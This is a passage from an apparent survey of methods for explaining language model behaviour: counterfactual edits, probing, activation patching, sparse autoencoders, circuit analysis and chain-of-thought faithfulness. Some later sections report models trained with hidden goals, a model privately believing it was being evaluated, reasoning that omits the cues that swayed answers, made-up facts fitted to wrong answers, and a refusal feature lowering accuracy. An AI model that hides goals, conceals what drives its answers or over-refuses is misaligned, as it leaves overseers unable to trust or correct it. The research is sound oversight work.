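One test used a model that detects duplicate questions and was 98.2% confident that "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" duplicated a similar question. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet replacing it with "woman" changed the prediction to "not duplicate". Thirteen graduate students studied examples like this with their SHAP scores, tried their own edits and then predicted the model's response to new ones. On edits chosen because they contradicted the SHAP scores, the students' predictions were wrong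 about 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Because the edits were chosen this way, the error rate is a poor measure of SHAP in general, but the result shows that a few well-chosen edits can add information to a list of scores.

The method needs pairs of original and edited sentences to learn from, and *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that many classification tasks have none. Newer LLMs removed this obstacle because they can write an edit from instructions alone. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, used three prompts to explain DistilBERT, a small classifier. The LLM first named general features that might have led to the label, such as tone or ambiguity. It then listed the words connected with those features, and finally changed as few of those words as possible. The researchers ran DistilBERT on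 the results, using 250 texts from each dataset:

| LLM writing the edits | Film reviews, labels changed | News topics, labels changed | Sentence pairs, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 97.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.4% | 36.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 84.8% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 led on news topics partly because it made larger edits. Its edited texts scored 0.63 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.88 for the other two models. Without the first two prompts, GPT-3.5's success rate on film reviews fell from 86% to 59%, while text-davinci-003's barely changed. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a follow-up, tried a two-step prompt and a single prompt on the same kind of classifier.

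A high success rate is weak evidence that the LLM identified how DistilBERT classifies reviews, because any competent classifier should change its label when a bad review becomes a good one. The list of features is also only a guess, since the LLM received DistilBERT's label but none of DistilBERT's outputs for other texts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give the LLM those responses. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts. An LLM agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The code returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the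 error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus.

### How accurately do edits measure a concept's effect?

Gat and colleagues tested LLM-written edits on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten each text to change its food, service, ambiance or noise. They compared the effect measured with an LLM's edit to the effect measured with the human edit. The alternative was matching, which looks for an existing review that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar. The table gives the average error over five models, from DistilBERT to Llama 2 13B, and 24 kinds of change:

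| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error averaging ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a model trained on ChatGPT's edits | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

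Written edits had much lower errors than matching, though matching was up to 1,000 times faster. The error from matching depends on which reviews are available. When the human edits were among the candidates, the best matching method's error fell to 0.09.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. They wrote down a causal model of how a text comes about instead of asking people for edits. In their simulation of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. GPT-4o turned each set of values into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, recalculated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and background details. Two other datasets simulated medical forum posts and interviews with nurses.

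On these texts, LLM-written edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues also checked how often each method put the effects of two changes in the right order. Matching scored 0.74 and the LLM's edits scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Gat and colleagues had proved that counterfactual methods always rank average effects correctly if the edited texts get the same average prediction as true counterfactuals would.

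Toker and colleagues think LLMs did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do, so the benchmark rewarded imitation of human editing. Their own benchmark, LIBERTy, may favour matching for a similar reason, since the candidate texts come from the same simulation as the correct answers. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every kind of text, but the LLM's low score on LIBERTy is a good reason not to assume a fluent edit is accurate.

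### When a model edits its own input

A self-generated counterfactual is an edit that an LLM writes to explain its own decision. The LLM labels a text, then writes a version that should get a different label. Researchers check this explanation by having the LLM label the new version in a new conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used this kind of check and found that the results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

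Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The edit had to produce a specified output:

| Task | Valid edits, Llama 3.3 70B | Text changed in valid edits, Llama 3.3 70B | Valid edits, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94% | 42% | 42–99% |
| Decisions such as loans | 90% | 30% | 33–90% |
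| Financial tweets | 88% | 48% | 65–88% |
| Sentence pairs | 87% | 38% | 23–91% |
| Predicting income | 67% | 9% | 0–100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 13% | 5% | 0–13% |

The zero for income comes from Gemma 2 9B, which produced almost no usable edits on that task. The rates for arithmetic are low partly because the test was stricter, requiring the model to reach one particular number. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans and ends up weighing 16 pounds. When asked to edit the problem so that the answer became 25, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed the 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Changing the 2 to 3.5 would have made the correct answer 25.

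Mistral Small's success on arithmetic rose from 0% in a new conversation to 86% when the earlier exchange stayed in the context, probably because the context then included the answer the model was supposed to reach. Asking models to identify the important words before editing had mixed effects, and it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's success on decisions from 90% to 47%.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured minimality exactly. They described people and houses using only two to four features, and asked seven LLMs for a prediction on every possible combination of feature values, fewer than 2,000 per task. They could then find the nearest input that would change each prediction. To measure distance, they calculated how far each feature moved as a fraction of its range, and averaged this over the features.

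Suppose a model predicts that a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 5,000 square feet costs less than $1.5 million, and the smallest edit that would change this prediction is adding 1,000 square feet. That edit has a distance of about 0.03 from the original house. Raising every feature to its maximum has a distance of about 0.59, which is 0.56 more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose this largest possible house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the prediction. The edit is valid, but it shows only that bigger houses cost more.

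When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, o3's edits were always valid but overshot by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were minimal. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the share of minimal edits rose to 14.9%, but many edits became too small to change the model's prediction. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. A user who relied on these edits would often be wrong about what the model would do.

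Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 always identified the nearest of four options in a separate test. Unstable predictions do not explain them either. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the edits that failed on the income task also failed under 50 rewordings of the question. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found that it described the decision as another model's and never included what DeepSeek-R1 itself would predict. Instructing the model to consider its own prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

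Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and sentence pairs. With the plain prompt, the share of successful edits to film reviews rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across the experiments, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and they also tested whether the edits were minimal.

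The improvement with size may not reflect self-knowledge. The prompt asked for an edit that would change the decision of "the classifier", without saying that the classifier was the model itself. A large model can succeed by writing a clearly positive review and then recognising it as positive. Swapping edits between models would help to test this. If another model's edits worked equally well, knowledge of the task would be enough to explain the success.

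Kalyvas and colleagues also report that asking the model for the important words first made edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but less faithful. In their results, this loss is small. On average across the 20 combinations of model and task, 63% of these edits worked, compared with 62% for the plain prompt and 65% when the model could see its original decision while editing.

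Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a model little incentive to learn to predict its own responses. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state how their answers would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues train models on the results of CHIVE's experiments and report substantial improvement on new cases, including prompts from a different source.

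### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A counterfactual that passes the check is the result of an experiment. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and two inputs differ only in the edit, the edit caused the change in output. If the model picks tokens at random, researchers need repeated runs, such as CHIVE's 30 responses to each prompt.

The experiment does not show which part of the edit was responsible. The shorter version of the film review replaced three words, and any one of them might have been enough. Some changes in output have no stable, identifiable cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial edits to the prompt. They filter out such cases, along with edits that change several things at once. They also limit their explanations to behaviour. Renaming the parameters showed that the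 names misled Gemma, but it did not show what happened inside the network.

Claims about the world need separate evidence from claims about a model's predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and would have predicted low risk at 110. Running the model again can confirm this, but it only shows how the prediction changes when a number in the prompt changes. Whether lowering the man's blood pressure with treatment would protect his heart is a medical question, and the model could be wrong about it.

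In LIBERTy's simulations, the researchers can compare the true effects with the effects on a model's predictions. Changing an applicant's age shifted the true probabilities of the quality ratings by a total of 0.913 on average, but GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.355. Toker and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to respond less to demographic details. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o should report the smaller effect, even though that figure is wrong for the simulated applicants.

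The choice of edit still depends on assumptions about the world. A researcher who changes only the gender stated in an application measures the model's direct response to gender. If gender also affects education and work experience, as in the simulation, the researcher might change those too and measure a different effect. Both are real effects on the model's prediction, but the researcher cannot tell from running the model which one to report to an applicant who asks whether gender mattered.

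## What do methods that look inside the model explain?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability measure and alter a network's activations to study the steps between prompt and output, such as how Gemma's network turned misleading parameter names into an error. Editing a prompt cannot show those steps. Gradients and relevance propagation also use activations, but mainly to score the words of the prompt. Probing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders help researchers find what information the network holds and which of its parts use it.

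### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on texts with known labels, record the activations at one layer and train the probe on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. A simple probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations for one token, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the layer contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can read.

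A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose a researcher trained a probe on the loan officer's activations to detect applicants from minority religions. The probe would probably succeed even if the model treated all religions alike, because the prompt states the religion and the model has to represent the prompt. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing correlation with causation in this way as the main pitfall of probing, and recommends altering the activations afterwards to see whether the output changes. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model might store it in a more complicated form than the probe can detect.

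### Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment on the network. Researchers choose two prompts that should lead to different outputs, run the model on both, and then run it on the second prompt again with one component's activation copied from the first run. Lan and colleagues give the usual score for component k as

Δ(k) = F(second prompt, with k from the first run) − F(second prompt)

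where F is often a difference between two logits, the token scores that go into the final softmax. Suppose the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "reject" is +1 for one version of a loan application and −1 for a version with a different religion. If copying one component from the first run raises the second figure from −1 to +0.4, then Δ is 1.4, and that component carries much of the effect of religion on the decision.

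The result shows that the component can change the output for these prompts, but not what the component computes or whether it is necessary. Lan and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the choice of prompts, that mixing two runs can put the network into states it never normally reaches, and that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which components look important.

### Sparse autoencoders

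A single neuron in a network often responds to things that seem unrelated. In one famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

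fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the total, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b. The standard loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions dᵢ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty on active features by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

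An activation vector of (3, 4) can be reproduced by two features that point along the axes, with strengths of 3 and 4, or by one feature that points at (3, 4), with a strength of 5. The strengths total 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too small, since the loss is lowest when the single feature's strength is 4.95 rather than 5.

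The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so people or language models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Lan and colleagues point out that a feature named for a concept may fail to respond to some cases of it. The name also doesn't show how the feature affects the output. Researchers test that by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs, which they call steering.

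The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This is an old, rough estimate, but researchers had no agreed way to judge the loss. Anthropic (2024) said that training SAEs on larger models was computationally intensive and that it had no gold-standard measure of SAE quality. A post listed in *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* announced that Google DeepMind's team had negative results with SAEs on practical tasks and was giving SAEs lower priority.

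In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the extra network may be unnecessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model that had persuaded much of the field that superposition occurs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites one of Goodfire's stronger results, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The post notes that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

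Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons with trained tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. The older view still has support. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published three months earlier, treats overlapping neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading a network's weights directly.

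### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side with their own weights. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

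A simple way to solve the task is to find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice and output the one left. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They developed path patching, which changes a head's signal only along its direct connections to a chosen later part of the network, excluding effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement signals from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer.

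Three heads in the late layers did most to raise the score of the right name. They placed 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads attending entirely to a given name, that name appeared among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them name movers. Patching the signals that direct the name movers' attention revealed four more heads, and patching the inputs of those four revealed the heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

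| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals a repetition |
| Induction | Detects the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
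| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Replaces the name movers when researchers disable them |

Disabling all three name movers unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. A small change after removing a component does not show that the component was unused.

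They tested the circuit by replacing the signals of all the other heads with averages. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's logit difference, so matching it is a weak test. A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether both still behave alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore omits something that the model can use for this task.

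The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of cases where the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

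They left out the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Disabling every MLP after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to this example, using sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which differs from the earlier figure, presumably because it scores the answers differently or uses different prompts.

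### A price check in Alpaca

Wang and colleagues traced the network first and described an algorithm from what they found. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, wrote down possible algorithms and then searched for them in the network. They studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They instructed it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

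All four algorithms they considered solve the task perfectly, so correct answers cannot reveal which one Alpaca uses. The algorithms differ in what they compute along the way:

| Algorithm | Intermediate value | Best agreement with Alpaca | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
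| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

To measure agreement, the researchers copied an intermediate value from one prompt's run to another's. Suppose the first prompt has a range of $2 to $6 and a price of $4, so the answer is yes. The second has a range of $5 to $9 and a price of $3, which is not above the lower limit. If the left boundary algorithm runs on the first prompt but uses "not above the lower limit" from the second, its answer changes to no. The researchers then copied the matching part of Alpaca's activations from the second run to the first, and counted it as agreement if Alpaca also switched to no.

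The matching part is hard to find because the value may be spread over thousands of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Alpaca, so that a group of the new coordinates carries the value. Users of the original method had to choose the size of that group, but Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. Where the search succeeded, each value needed only 5% to 10% of the vector. The boundary checks were clearest around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price in the prompt, and the model later copied the results to the final token.

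A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could produce agreement even where no such algorithm exists. Wu and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task. Agreement reached 0.69, about the same as always guessing the more common answer, and fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, a rotation learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 gave an agreement of 0.95 when tested on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Agreement stayed at 0.83 when they added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. These transfers are stronger evidence for the boundary checks than the original scores. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, agreement was 0.71, which suggests that it was using the same procedure and narrowly failing.

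Wu and colleagues say that even perfect agreement would establish only one correct description of the mechanism, perhaps among several. Failing to find an algorithm would not prove that the model doesn't use it, and the method can test only the algorithms that researchers think of. Lan and colleagues cite later theoretical work suggesting that causal abstraction, the framework behind these tests, can become too permissive to be informative.

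### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that quite different circuits can account for the same behaviour. They treated GPT-2 as about 32,500 connections between its components, and searched for small sets that could do the name task with all the other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. The model gave the right name every time with either of two sets, one of 1,158 connections and one of 1,289, though the two had only 96 connections in common. Across the sets from 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared at least once, but only 11 appeared in every set.

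Older search methods were also unstable. One method gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it checked the heads of a layer, and another did so when they changed only the names in the sentences. They conclude that such circuits are still meaningful and affect the output, but that no one should call any single circuit *the* mechanism for a task.

Their stronger claim, that several such circuits operate when the model runs normally, is less well supported. When they removed only the first set of connections from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. A set that works alone may therefore fail alongside other connections, and may do something different when the whole model runs.

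One of their smallest sets suggests how this could happen. It has only three connections but gets 86.7% of the names right. It runs through a head that Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover. Because the inputs that direct this head's attention are cut off, it should weight all earlier tokens about equally. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". If so, the three connections pick the right name because it occurs less often, unlike the procedure that Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

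Lan and colleagues argue for auditing this research, partly because studies have produced conflicting results. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one network's mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and would turn the lessons into guidelines. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their initial guidelines include testing a method on random networks, as Wu and colleagues did, and reporting results on random samples rather than chosen examples.

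### What leading laboratories explain now

Anthropic's researchers have used these methods to explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it apparently could have given the right one. *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but that its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers traced the errors to features that detect harm, which interacted with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, but the intervention is good evidence that the refusal feature contributed to the errors.

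Much of the newer work looks for what a model represents but does not write down. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe activations in ordinary text. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods, because the training rewards descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activations, whether or not they are true.

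In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to explain its behaviour. The team with access only to the model's outputs failed to find the goal. The exercise does not show how much looking inside the model helped, because searching the training data was also among the most effective techniques. According to Anthropic, automated auditors with natural language autoencoders later found the cause of the same kind of problem without the training data.

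Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from reverse-engineering whole models towards specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. In the year before the update, it put more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

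### Why other fields rarely look inside

Calderon and Reichart found few mechanistic papers outside language research, partly because a hospital or bank cannot read the activations of a closed model. Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for small models, since Lan and colleagues say this research needs fewer resources than many other fields. Expertise is scarcer than computing power. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on such research.

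Lan and colleagues think the lack of standards also discourages people in medicine and other high-stakes fields from using these methods, because they cannot certify the findings. But a certified finding could still be the wrong kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to explain most of one model's behaviour on one type of sentence. A list of attention heads would not tell a rejected applicant which facts led to the refusal unless someone connected it to the income and debt in the application.

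People who consider internal methods necessary reply that explanations based only on behaviour can be wrong about the process. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an explanation method by whether it can, in principle, identify a model's true internal causes. The price task supports this view, because four different algorithms give the same correct answers and only experiments on the activations could tell them apart.

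How much this matters depends on the question. Researchers could tell from the paired loan applications that religion affected decisions, without examining the network, and an applicant or regulator may need nothing more. Researchers have more difficulty testing for something they cannot edit in the prompt, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being evaluated. Lindsey expects such cases to become more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

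## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A user can ask a language model to explain an answer even if it gave the answer without writing out any reasoning. But the model writes the explanation like any other text, by predicting tokens, so the explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer.

A language model can explain its own answer in three main ways. It can write a chain of thought before answering, which becomes part of its input and may or may not influence the answer. It can give a reason afterwards, which is too late to influence the answer. It can also score how much each word of its input mattered, as LIME and SHAP do.

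### Reasons that misstate the text

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared reasons written before and after the answer. One of their three datasets consists of simple puzzles. A passage includes facts such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", along with irrelevant ones, and the model has to name the person who hangs out with a student. The correct explanation is always a pair of facts, so a program can check it. Ye and Durrett measured whether the explanation matched the passage (factuality) and whether the answer followed from the explanation (consistency). These are the results for two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT:

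| Model and order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When InstructGPT answered before explaining, its explanations nearly always supported its answers, but almost half of them misstated the passage. In 89.6% of cases, either the answer was right and the explanation factual, or both were wrong. The model apparently often made up a fact to fit a wrong answer. When it explained first, its answer could contradict a factual explanation. In a question from another dataset about which of two men was older, it correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then chose the man born in 1835.

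Neither measure tests faithfulness. If a model misreads a passage and repeats the misreading in its explanation, the explanation is false about the passage but may be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Ye and Durrett still used estimates of how factual each explanation was to judge which answers to trust, and this improved InstructGPT's results on all three datasets.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

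Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness more directly, by adding a cue to the prompt that could bias the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a simplified example. A model is asked whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6, and correctly works out that it is 6. But when the prompt suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3, without mentioning the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues also used worked examples in which the right option was always A, and edits that could lead the model to rely on stereotypes.

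A chain of thought fails this test if the cue changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. A reader would then misunderstand why the model chose that answer. Turpin and colleagues found such cases, and the paired loan applications that differed only in religion used the same logic with a more realistic cue. Passing doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, because it could mention this cue and omit others.

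Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue, and so should not be expected to mention it. This is a good reason not to call the omission dishonest, but a weaker defence of the explanation's faithfulness, because the explanation will mislead a reader who relies on it whether or not the model recognised the cue.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published a hidden-cue test of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that such tests are becoming less useful because the cues sway newer models less often, leaving researchers few changed answers to examine. It cites Anthropic's statement, in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation, that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning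 is faithful. The argument is more convincing for crude hints than for realistic cues such as the applicant's religion in the loan test.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and collected 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then changed the reasoning in four ways:

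- **Cutting it short.** They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer was already the same, the remaining sentences had not changed it.
- **Adding a mistake.** They replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changed, the model was probably ignoring the reasoning.
- **Replacing it with dots.** If dots had raised accuracy as much as the reasoning, the benefit might have come from extra computation that the text did not describe.
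- **Paraphrasing it.** If accuracy had fallen, the original wording might have contained information that people could not read.

Dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing barely affected it. The benefit of the reasoning therefore seemed to come from its content. The results of the other two tests varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns below give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning or added a mistake:

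| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
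| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's original reasoning gave the right answer, 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written calculation.

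These results support the view that a model needs its written reasoning on tasks it cannot do otherwise. Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60% of the algebra answers, but less than 10% of the answers on the three easiest tasks. The logic questions fit this pattern less well, because the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning is false. A model that can answer a science question without written reasoning may also give the right reasons for its answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if it is written after the answer is effectively fixed. Parcalabescu and Frank add that when the reasoning hardly improves accuracy, a mistake in it may leave the answer unchanged because the model is relying on the question.

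Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, too, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. The argument that a model needs its reasoning therefore applies to fewer tasks as models improve. A model such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which performs better without written reasoning than earlier models did, may not need written steps for algebra problems that required them in 2023.

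### Scores for the model's own input

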